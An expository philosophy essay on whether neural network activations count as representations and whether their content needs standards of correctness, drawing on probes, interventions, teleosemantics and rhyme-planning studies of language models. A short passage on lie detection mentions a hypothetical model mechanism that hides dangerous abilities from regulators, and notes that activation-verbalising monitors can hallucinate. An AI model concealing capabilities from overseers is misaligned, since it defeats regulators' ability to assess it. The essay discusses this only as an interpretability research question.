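# Whether AI Systems' Internal States Need Normative Criteria to Count as Representations

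## What it means for an internal state to represent something

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a map stands for a city. Cognitive scientists also posit mental representations, which are states inside an organism that are about things, usually outside it, and that help explain how the organism deals with them. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, traces the modern discussion to the psychologist Franz Brentano, who in 1874 made "direction toward an object" the distinguishing feature of the mental. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now make similar claims, such as that a pattern of numbers inside a network represents a horse, the position of the discs on a game board, or the truth of a sentence.

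Reports that an internal state represents something raise two disputed questions. The first is whether a state represents anything if it can respond only to what is in front of the system. The second is whether a researcher can work out what a state represents just from what it resembles and what causes it, or also needs some idea of what would make the state correct.

### Activations, probes and interventions

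A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training sets the weights by adjusting them gradually, over millions or billions of examples, so that the network does better at some task. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activation. Researchers treat an activation as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

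The unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use this kind of agreement to explain how researchers test whether a model represents the grammatical number of the subject. The following example illustrates the test with three invented numbers, though a real activation may have thousands.

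Suppose that one layer's activation just before the verb is (2, 5, 1) when the subject is "keys" and (−1, 5, −0.5) when it is "key". A researcher collects many sentences whose subjects she knows to be singular or plural, and trains a probe, a small classifier, to tell the two kinds apart from their activations. A linear probe finds a direction in the activation space, here w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and measures how far each activation extends along it. For "keys" the result is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and for "key" it is −1. The probe classes anything above zero as plural. If it also does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activation carries information about number in a form that a simple readout can extract.

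The network may still make no use of that information. To find out, the researcher intervenes on the activation and observes what happens to the output. Subtracting 2w from the activation for "keys" leaves (0.8, 5, −0.6), which scores zero, so the probe can no longer tell plural from singular. Subtracting 3w gives (0.2, 5, −1.4), which scores −1, just as "key" did. The middle number, which may relate to something else, stays at 5 in both cases. If the network now writes "is" instead of "are", that is good evidence that it used this direction to choose the verb. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment on real models in which erasing information about number made subject–verb agreement worse.

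### Vehicle and content

In this example the direction w, or the activation's position along it, is the vehicle, the physical or computational state that does the representing. The content is that the subject is plural. The target is what the representation is about on this occasion, here the subject of this particular sentence.

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, often use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. Iwan Williams (2024) collects examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* One well-known paper describes features as connected by weights, which places them inside the network. Another gives the colour red and a dog's snout as features, which places them in the world, or at least in the picture, but elsewhere calls features directions in activation space. Distinguishing vehicle from content separates two research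 questions. One is what an image classifier represents, for example dogs or merely fluffy-looking things. The other is which part of the network represents it, for example a single unit or a direction across many units, and in which layer. A feature in the sense of a direction is a vehicle, so finding one does not settle what it represents.

Martínez separates two further questions that are easy to confuse. The status question is what makes a state a representation, and the content question is what that state represents. For instance, many neuroscientists think that certain cells in an animal's brain represent places, and a theory of content should explain why they represent places rather than days of the week.

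### Information, usability and use

Machine-learning researchers commonly call any activation between input and output a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that the word is now used so liberally that it no longer picks out a useful theoretical kind. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, are more forgiving. They presume that people who use the word loosely have a stricter sense in mind, in which the state encodes something the system can exploit. The fullest attempt to sort out the usage is *Use and usability*, by Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. They distinguish three levels and insist that the higher ones suit different research but are no better.

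At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, in the statistical sense of "information". Yetman gives the standard formula, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H(R) measures how unpredictable the state R is and H(R|z) measures how unpredictable it remains to someone who knows z. R carries information about z whenever the difference is above zero. On this usage, a person's heart rate represents her excitement. This permissive usage lets engineers compare the properties of different activations without first settling what a representation is. But the formula is symmetric, so her excitement also carries information about her heart rate, whereas a city does not represent the map that represents it.

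Level 1 also has no principle for identifying error. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches to the left for an object on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet her internal states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's. A state at Level 1 doesn't have one definite content either. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a patch of texture, so at Level 1 it represents all three.

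Level 2 also requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals, be in a format the system could use, or both. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but it is too tangled for a simple readout to extract. A linear probe can extract it from later stages of the visual system. The probe for singular and plural provides the same kind of evidence.

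Level 2 allows researchers to say that a representation is mistaken, but only relative to a task they assume. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do for the sake of argument, that an outlet excites the brain's face area exactly as a face does. A Level 1 researcher would say that the area correctly represents "face or outlet", which is an instance of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A Level 2 researcher, who assumes that the area's task is to identify other people, can instead call the response a mistake. But Baker and colleagues grant that Level 2 provides no way to settle which description of the task is right. It also leaves open whether the rest of the system ever uses the information.

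At Level 3, a state must have downstream effects. Electrical stimulation of the face area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs their recognition of faces. The intervention on w is the same kind of evidence. Errors at this level are individual events with specific causes. When a hand closes on empty air, for example, the researcher looks for the internal state whose effect would have been appropriate if an object had been there.

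Even so, we can know that a state has effects without knowing what it represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and causes the frog to try to catch prey, but they still argue over whether the state represents "frog food" or "small moving object". The answer determines whether a frog that snaps at a moving piece of cardboard has made an error. A stroke might also change the snapping without changing what the frog's brain represents about worms. Baker and colleagues conclude that claims about content at Level 3, as at Level 2, depend on hypotheses about the system's goals and what its parts contribute to them. Level 3 also excludes states that will be used only in the future, such as a foreign phrase that someone has learnt by sound but does not yet understand.

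Some researchers think about representations at one level and publish at another. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark both levels with stickers. In this small, informal poll, some visitors marked a higher level for their thinking than for their publishing, and none did the reverse.

### The absence claim

According to the absence claim, which at least partly answers the status question, a state is a representation only if it can stand for something that is not present. Somebody crossing a strange city needs a map because most of the city is out of sight, but a creature can perhaps simply react to something in front of it. Martínez describes a fielder who catches a ball by running so that it appears to move at a constant speed. On this description, she needs no inner model of where the ball will land. By contrast, philosophers call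 abilities such as imagining and planning "representation-hungry" because they involve things that are distant, abstract or non-existent, and it is hard to see how to explain these abilities without internal states that stand in for those things.

The claim is about a capacity, so it allows that the thing represented is often present. But it doesn't explain what "present" means, and a thing can be absent because it is out of view, because it is in the past or future, or because it doesn't exist. When the language model reaches its verb, the word "keys" is several words back but still part of the text the model is processing, and it isn't obvious whether that makes the word absent in the relevant sense. In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin challenge the idea that studying how creatures cope with the absent and the abstract can advance the debate about representations.

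Representing something absent is different from representing something wrongly. A plan for tomorrow's dinner is about something absent and may be accurate, while someone who mistakes the outlet in front of her for a face is wrong about something present. One can therefore accept the absence claim without accepting that content depends on norms, or vice versa.

### The norm claim and its two readings

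According to the norm claim, resemblance and causal relations are not enough to determine a state's content, and some standard of correctness is also needed. Resemblance here includes structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.

Martínez introduces the problem with the simple case of tree rings. The number of rings matches the age of the tree as long as the climate has been normal, but severe droughts or fires can leave a tree with too few. Calling the number "too few" already assumes that the normal years set the standard. Martínez observes that if scientists choose that standard, their theory describes what a state represents for scientists, when they wanted to know what it represents for the system that contains it.

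On the constitutive reading of the norm claim, the standard is part of what gives the state its content. Without it, the state would have causes and effects but no content. On the interpretive reading, the standard is only what an interpreter needs to find the content. A codebreaker who assumes that an intercepted message is sensible German relies on a norm of this kind. Her assumption helps her read the message, but the message would have meant the same thing even if nobody had tried to read it.

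The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* mention two principles that philosophers have used to pick out the "best fit" between states and contents. One is Donald Davidson's principle of charity, by which an interpreter should choose contents that make the system largely accurate and coherent. The other appeals to biological function. Either principle could determine what a state's content is, or only help a researcher find it. Under either one, two assignments of content could also fit equally well.

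Opponents of the norm claim think that the right causal and structural facts are enough for a state to represent something. Yetman proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. None of these conditions mentions a function or a standard of correctness. Yetman also does not tie representation to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she still has a map. A defender of norms may reply that Yetman's idea of using information "in a content-relevant way" reintroduces a standard of correctness.

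### Four things called normative

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "normative", which writers on meaning and mind use for at least four different things.

The weakest normative criterion is that a state has correctness conditions. A state that represents the subject of a sentence as plural is accurate if the subject is plural and inaccurate if it isn't. Philosophers dispute whether this alone counts as normative. If people ought to speak the truth, then they ought to apply "green" only to green things, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this obligation comes from the rule about truthfulness, not from the meaning of the word. The philosopher Paul Boghossian considers the complaint that "correct", used in this way, is not a genuinely normative term, and asks how much this matters for those who want to explain meaning in natural terms.

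Something can have a function that it fails to perform without having correctness conditions. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, so a heart that stops has malfunctioned, even though it doesn't represent anything. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that makes content depend on function, explains misrepresentation as a failure to perform a function. The function may come from natural selection or from training, and Millière and Buckner allow that for some artificial systems it might come from the designers' intentions.

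Wedgwood (2007), in *Normativism defended*, argues that principles of correctness and rationality define every concept and every mental attitude. On this view, having a concept requires a disposition to meet basic rational requirements, such as accepting fundamental inferences. If someone agreed that all keys are metal and that a particular object is a key, but didn't see that this bears on whether the object is metal, we would have reason to doubt that she understood "all". Wedgwood attributes lapses in reasoning to interference with the disposition.

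An explanatory purpose is a standard set by the researcher. Assigning a particular content to an internal state meets that standard if it helps her explain or predict what the system does, and a researcher with a different aim may need to assign a different content. Baker and colleagues give the example of recorded brain activity that is unique to one person and is used as a login. What the activity represented in that person's brain doesn't matter for this purpose.

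None of these is a moral norm. A stopped heart is not morally at fault, and neither is a network that writes "is" after "keys". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls functional norms "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Moral questions do arise about what networks conceal. Williams and colleagues imagine one mechanism that hides dangerous abilities from regulators and another that withholds the home addresses of public figures, and they would remove only the first. That judgement is about how the mechanisms affect people, and it presupposes that someone has already worked out what the mechanisms represent.

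### Reading beliefs and goals from activations

These questions matter in practice for detecting a model's lies from its internal states. Williams and colleagues give the usual definition of lying, which is stating something one does not believe. A lie detector that works on activations therefore has to identify what the model believes and compare it with what the model states. If the direction it reads merely correlates with belief in the test data, the detector will fail when that correlation does not hold. A model may also make a false statement either because it represents the facts correctly but says otherwise, or because its internal state is mistaken. Distinguishing dishonesty from error requires a view of what the state represents and when it would be accurate.

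Goals are harder still, because a goal usually concerns something that has not happened yet. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (johnswentworth and Petersen, 2025) compares the hope of reading a system's goals off its physical make-up with the old philosophical project of explaining in natural terms how any state can be about anything. Some newer tools translate activations directly into words. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the verbalising component of such a tool can hallucinate the cognition a monitor is looking for. To detect this, the monitor needs another way to establish what the activation represents.

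## A horse detector that fires at a cow: correlation and error

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* describes a hypothetical network that cleans up noisy images and has an activation vector for horses. When the network receives a picture of a cow at night, the vector becomes active, and the network cleans up the picture as though it showed a horse. Most people would say that the network had mistaken the cow for a horse. But a researcher who knows only what activates the vector could just as well say that it stands for "horse or cow at night", in which case the network has made no mistake.

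When labeling vectors, researchers often find one that responds to several unrelated things and conclude that it has several meanings. In the imagined case, the vector has one meaning, which the network sometimes misapplies. Researchers can't tell these two possibilities apart from a list of what activates the vector.

### Choosing the best correlate

Suppose a researcher shows a network 1,000 images: 100 of horses, 50 of cows at night and 850 of other things. The state she is studying fires on 95 of the horses, 40 of the cows and 5 of the others, or 140 images in all. She can compare possible contents using the formula for information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z). For a state that fires with probability p, the unpredictability H, in bits, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

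The state fires on 14% of the images, so H(R) = −0.14 log₂ 0.14 − 0.86 log₂ 0.86 ≈ 0.584 bits.

We can now take "horse" as the content. The state fires on 95% of the horses and on 45 of the 900 other images, or 5%. Someone who knows whether an image shows a horse can therefore predict with 95% confidence whether the state will fire. This knowledge reduces the uncertainty about the firing from 0.584 bits to 0.286, so the firing carries about 0.30 bits of information about "horse".

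The state fires on 135 of the 150 "horse or cow at night" images (90%, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether it fires) and on 5 of the other 850 (0.6%, which leaves 0.052 bits). The weighted average is 0.15 × 0.469 + 0.85 × 0.052 ≈ 0.115 bits. The firing therefore carries 0.584 − 0.115 ≈ 0.47 bits about "horse or cow at night".

If a state represents whatever it carries most information about, this one represents "horse or cow at night", and all 40 firings at cows are correct. Some errors remain, including a new kind, since the state should now have fired at the 10 cows it missed. But the researcher can go on to propose that the state represents "any of the 140 images that set it off".

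| Candidate content | Information | Fires when it shouldn't | Fails to fire when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.30 bits | 45 | 5 |
| Horse or cow at night | 0.47 bits | 5 | 15 |
| Any of the 140 images that set it off | 0.58 bits | 0 | 0 |

No candidate can do better than the last one, because the information a state carries about anything can't exceed the state's own entropy. So the rule "choose the best correlate" always selects a content on which the system never errs, unless something limits the candidates.

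One commenter on the dialogue blames the error on the researcher's list of labels, which contained only real things, such as horses, and says it should have included "looks like a horse". That may well be a better label, but it removes the error by changing what the state is about.

Rules of this kind have serious defenders. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* attributes to Chris Eliasmith the view that a state represents the thing it has the strongest statistical dependence with. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), Marius Usher argues that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, even if an object outside that class caused it on a given occasion. Usher claims that this solves the problem of error without appealing to functions.

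The result depends on the choice of statistic. An alternative to average information is how many times more probable each class becomes when the state fires. The probability of a horse rises from 10% to 68%, a factor of 6.8, while the probability of "horse or cow at night" rises from 15% to 96%, a factor of 6.4. "Horse" scores higher on this measure, so the firings at cows are errors again.

Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory gives the same ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains it, a simple mental term refers to the natural kind whose members set it off most reliably. Horses set the state off 95% of the time, cows at night 80%, and the two together 90%. The combined rate is an average, so it can never exceed the higher of the two. A narrower class can have a higher rate, though. The 95 horses that set the state off did so 100% of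 the time, and so did the 40 cows. Rupert excludes such classes by admitting only natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances.

I think this account is the best case that correlation alone can provide against the norm claim, since it allows for error without mentioning functions or standards. But it covers only natural kinds, and being the plural subject of a sentence is presumably not one. It can also give the wrong answer for natural kinds. A child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig, and on this account her thought would then refer to the question.

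### Dretske on information and learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with a much stricter notion of information. In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain given the state, as long as the background circumstances hold. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door, but it would stop doing so if squirrels started ringing doorbells. By this standard, the state in the example indicates neither "horse", which is 68% likely when the state fires, nor "horse or cow at night", which is 96% likely.

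Strict indication rules out error, because a state can indicate a horse only if there is a horse. Dretske allowed for error by appealing to learning. During training, a teacher makes sure that the pupil sees real horses in good light, and the pupil's state comes to mean "horse". If a cow later triggers that state, it misrepresents the cow as a horse.

Jerry Fodor, who became the best-known critic of this approach, replied that learning has no clear end. He added that a cow seen at night just before training finished would also have set off the state, so the pupil could equally have learnt "horse or cow at night". The teacher did intend to teach "horse", but an intention already has content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

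Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, so that an error is a failure to perform that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a difficulty he found with this himself. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

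Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, presents these difficulties as a dilemma. If indication during learning has to be perfect, content is definite, but real learners make mistakes throughout their training and go on learning for decades. If a looser correlation is enough, learners can make mistakes, but a state such as the horse detector correlates with many things, and nothing selects one of them as its content.

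### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor named the disjunction problem in 1984. If a state means whatever causes it, it can never be mistaken, because a state caused by both horses and cows would mean "horse or cow". The problem also arises when nobody is mistaken. A friend's talk about his childhood dog may remind someone of her childhood cat, but her thought doesn't mean "cat or talk of dogs". A causal theory must therefore explain how people think about absent things, as well as how they make errors.

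His solution uses no functions. Applied to the example, the state means "horse" if it satisfies three conditions:

1. It is a law that horses set the state off.
2. Anything else that sets it off does so only because horses do, and horses do not depend on it in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, whichever connection came first.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food.

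Cows at night set off the state because they look like horses. If horses stopped setting it off, these cows would stop too, but if better night vision stopped the state from firing at cows, horses would still set it off. On Fodor's theory, the state therefore means "horse" and firing at a cow is an error, however many cows the network encounters. The theory depends on what would happen if these connections changed, which the table of correlations doesn't show.

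The theory has trouble with direct interventions. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that an electrode could produce a brain state regardless of what normally causes it. Interpretability researchers do the equivalent whenever they add a vector to an activation. Producing the "horse" state this way doesn't depend on horses, so the theory's second condition fails and the state doesn't mean "horse".

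Another difficulty is that horses affect the network only through patterns of pixels. If horses started to look different, they would no longer set off the state, but the old patterns would. The state's connection to horses therefore depends on its connection to those patterns, and not the reverse, which suggests that the state means a horse-like pattern. Firing when a cow at night produces this pattern is then not an error.

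Critics also ask why the dependence should hold. If the answer is that the state means "horse" and the network takes cows for horses, the theory is circular. Fodor's defenders can say instead that the cow looks like a horse, which is a fact about shapes and light. But that answer makes the pattern seem an even stronger candidate for what the state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Fodor assumes an "intact" perceiver, presumably one whose perceptual system works properly. If so, the theory still relies on a standard of proper functioning in its background conditions.

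### Functions and the frog

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander centre their theories on functions, and usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection favoured it for doing. They disagree about the frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things.

For Millikan, the content of a state depends on the systems that use it. The frog's prey-catching system uses a visual state to direct the tongue. Frogs still have this system because it helped their ancestors survive, which it did when there was food where they snapped. The state therefore represents frog food. It need not have been reliable, as long as it coincided with food often enough to be useful.

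Neander holds that the content depends on what the visual system has the function of responding to. Selection can favour only sensitivities that animals actually have, and no frog's visual system was ever sensitive to nutritional value. It was sensitive to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the state represents. A frog can still make errors. One with a damaged thalamus, for example, will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

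A third candidate, "fly", is stricter than either. On that reading, even a frog that snaps at an edible beetle has made an error.

Fodor argued that selection can't determine which of these contents the frog's state has. If flies and small dark moving things always went together where frogs evolved, then snapping at one was just as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection is causal, so only the effects that helped keep animals alive count. This rules out accidental side effects like the heart's thump. But it doesn't distinguish between effects in the same causal chain, and the frog got its food by detecting small dark things. In Neander's example, a gene changes an antelope's haemoglobin, which increases its oxygen uptake, which lets it graze on higher and richer pasture. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects.

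Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how far Millikan's and Neander's theories can diverge. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state and climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way, a result she accepts, while on Neander's it means red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would eagerly run toward them.

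*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to solve the frog's problem. Others accept it, including Bergman, who argues that some representations have indeterminate content, compares this to the vagueness of ordinary words, and denies that it must extend to human beliefs. That seems reasonable for frogs, but it is less satisfactory for a researcher who wants to know whether a network has made a mistake, because the answer is yes under some of the acceptable contents and no under others.

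The horse detector has the same problem. Suppose training gives a network's parts functions, which is disputed. A follower of Millikan would look at the later layers, which use the state to restore the picture. Those layers succeeded in training because the pictures contained horses, so the state means "horse" and firing at the 40 cows is an error. A follower of Neander would look at what the state responds to, which is probably a certain outline. Many of the cows have that outline, so firing at them would be correct. Functions make error possible, but they don't settle whether the detector is wrong when it fires at one of these cows.

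A commenter on the dialogue objects that if none of his ancestors ever saw a cow at night, nothing selected against responding to one. Millikan can answer this because she asks what explained the past successes, and horses explained them whether or not a cow ever appeared.

### Error as failed prediction

Another commenter on the dialogue thinks that whether someone has wrongly identified an animal as a horse depends not on history but on what she goes on to expect, for example when she points a flashlight at it. If her state leads her to predict confidently that she will see a horse, and she sees a cow, she was wrong. If it leads her to predict a horse or a cow with equal probability, the state may simply mean "horse or cow at night".

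This test can separate two systems that have the same table of firings. Both could fire on the same 140 images but differ in what they then predict a lamp will reveal. One predicts a horse every time and is wrong about 40 cows and 5 other things. The other predicts a horse with 68% probability and a cow with 29%, which matches the frequencies. The firing has the same causes in both systems and differs only in its effects.

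Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, defend a similar view. They object to explaining representation by evolutionary function because a frog's evolutionary history lies outside the frog and can't play a causal role in what it does now. On their account, a state is supposed to indicate snakes rather than ropes if the system itself could later discover that it had mistaken a rope for a snake. They simulate a small circuit with units for "salt" and "sugar". Looking at something white can activate the "salt" unit. If it then doesn't taste salty, an error unit activates and inhibits the "salt" unit.

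By the same reasoning, they deny that an ordinary feed-forward network, which passes signals in only one direction, can be mistaken from its own perspective. If such a network classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, it has correctly detected wrinkles. Likewise, if a horse detector does nothing but output a label, its 40 firings at cows would be errors only by the standard of whoever wanted it to detect horses.

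But a prediction has content too, so the disjunction problem arises again. Suppose the horse state activates a second state, which a researcher reads as "the lamp will reveal a brown coat". Sometimes, after the horse state fires, the lamp reveals black and white patches instead. She could call the prediction false, or she could decide that the second state means "brown coat or patches", which would make the prediction true.

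Defenders of the view can try to stop the regress at the system's own inputs. If a network computes an expected brightness of 0.3 for some part of the image and receives 0.9, a circuit can subtract the expected value from the received one and get 0.6. Nobody has to interpret anything to establish that the two numbers differ.

However, a difference isn't necessarily an error. A thermostat also compares two numbers, the room temperature and the setting. When they differ, it heats the room, and nobody calls the setting a false prediction. The predictor differs in that it changes its internal state to fit the input, whereas the thermostat changes the room to fit the setting. These are causal facts, so an opponent of the norm claim can use them.

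Buckner bases a theory of content on this kind of correction. In this theory, a state represents whatever it reliably tends to carry better information about as the system learns from failed predictions. If, after enough checks by lamplight, the horse detector stops firing at cows and fires at nearly all horses, it was a horse detector that made mistakes. If learning doesn't change its response to cows, the case for "horse or cow at night" is much stronger. The mistakes no longer have to be part of the meaning, because content depends on the correlations that learning tends to produce rather than the current ones.

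That improves on choosing the best correlate, but it has problems. It needs a rule for which future circumstances count, since a detector that learnt only from daylight images might never lose its response to cows at night. A network that has stopped learning has no such future, unless we count what it would do if training resumed. Corrections can also be wrong, as when a confused friend insists that the cow was a horse. Buckner's "reliably" is meant to exclude such flukes, but then content depends on how correction normally goes, and "normally" needs an explanation that doesn't already assume which corrections are right.

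So the appeal to prediction doesn't need an evolutionary or training history, but I think it still needs a standard of correctness. It applies that standard to the system's predictions instead of the horse state. This makes the standard much easier to explain in causal terms, because predictions can be compared with the input. But the comparison directly tests only what the system predicts. The dialogue gives the example of a language model that writes that the Earth is flat, which is a correct prediction if those words came next in the text.

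## A rhyme word chosen before it is written: representing what is absent

An image set off the horse detector every time it fired, rightly or wrongly. But a poet who has decided to end her next line with "rabbit" is thinking of a word that isn't on the page yet. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that a language model can also select a rhyme word before writing it. Their experiment is a good test of the absence claim, because the internal state is active before the model writes the word.

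### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. They gave it the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features stand in for some of the original units, and they labelled the relevant features by looking at texts that activate them. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of the first line had activated features for its sound, and these had activated features for the two candidate words. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, as a model that produces one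 token at a time could, by writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and looking for a word that fits only when it reached the end.

Because the copy is imperfect, Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by changing activations in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", the final word is normally "rabbit" with a probability of 81% or "habit" with a probability of 19%. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, "habit" rose to 95%. When they replaced the features for the "it" sound with features for "ee", the most likely ending was "chimpanzee", at 42%.

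The features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. After "His hunger was", suppressing "rabbit" changed the continuation from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The researchers then suppressed both candidates, injected a feature for "green" from another poem, and let the model write the whole line again. In 500 attempts, about 73% of the lines ended in "green". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, injecting "green" worked only at the line-break token.

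Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, their copy of the model may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned the line. Across all the tasks they tried, their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, and acknowledge that the limits of their tools biased which examples they chose. The interventions are also drastic, since suppressing a feature here meant setting it to −10 times its original activation.

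One of the lines they list as a success for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare". If that line counts, the feature may have as much to do with the animal as with the word.

### Planning in other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't examine. They tried a simpler method on 23 models that anyone can download. To push a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", for example, they took the average activation at the end of lines rhyming with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines rhyming with "sick". They then added one and a half times the difference to the activation at a single token. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above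 bathed in a golden light", so steering changed the middle of the line as well as the rhyme.

They also checked whether the middle of an ordinary line leads up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply that last word again. Every model restored the rhyme more often than chance, even though the word it had been rhyming with was no longer in its input.

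Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models. Steering at the line break, where Claude's planning features were, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, Google models with 9 and 27 billion weights. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar pattern. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced this activation with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of its completions at the best layer, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and varied between 40% and 90%. In the other models the replacement had almost no effect. They relied on the last word of the first line throughout and did not use the information that the probe had found at the line break.

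Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans only if some internal state causes it to write a particular later word and also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for it. Being able to read off a future word from the model's internal states isn't enough to establish planning, because a probe could predict what comes next from a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, and that model has no need to plan. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an" because the word after that will be "accountant". In several Qwen 3 models, setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying such features by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had got wrong. With couplets, these models often identified a rhyme early but seldom wrote towards it.

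In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no sign of planning. The features that favoured "habit" mattered only at the last word.

Several of these results leave open what the steered state is about. A state that carries the sound "-ight" could be about the word the model is going to write or the word it has just read, since the two rhyme. Steering at the end of the first line may simply make the model continue as though that line had ended differently. This reading doesn't apply to "rabbit" or "accountant", because neither word appears in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues record "can't say" if the later word is already in the prompt, because the feature may be responding to that earlier occurrence.

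Both sides can therefore accept absence as useful evidence, whether or not it is part of what makes a state a representation. If the thing is missing from the input, a researcher can rule out the hypothesis that the state merely responds to it.

### Concepts the model uses but never writes

Features for a concept can also be active while the model writes a different word. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas active between the prompt and the answer, although neither contains the word "Texas". The model answered "Sacramento" when they replaced these features with ones for California, and "Constantinople" when they used ones for the Byzantine Empire.

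In another example, the model completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. By default, its features for "4 + 5" push it towards writing 9. When the text shows that a multiplication follows, these features also activate later ones that use 9 as an intermediate step. So the same features can lead the model to write a number or to calculate with it, depending on the rest of the text.

### Haugeland's stand-ins and representation-hungry tasks

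In 1991 the philosopher John Haugeland defined a representational system by three conditions. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, restates them roughly as follows:

1. The system coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present.
2. It does so by having something else stand in for that thing.
3. The stand-in is part of a general representational scheme.

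The planned rhyme fits these conditions well. The last word of the line doesn't exist when the model starts writing it, and the "rabbit" feature stands in for that word and guides the line. The model has similar features for "habit", "green" and presumably many other words. Facchin objects that the third condition is circular because it uses the word "representational". The condition could instead require that the system be able to produce a variety of related stand-ins, which the model can do.

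Three years later, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio used Haugeland's definition against philosophers who wanted to do without internal representations altogether. Those philosophers relied on examples such as insect-like robots, which move around by reacting directly to signals from their surroundings. Clark and Toribio accepted that such robots need no representations, but objected that the examples leave out "representation-hungry" tasks, which concern things that are absent or abstract.

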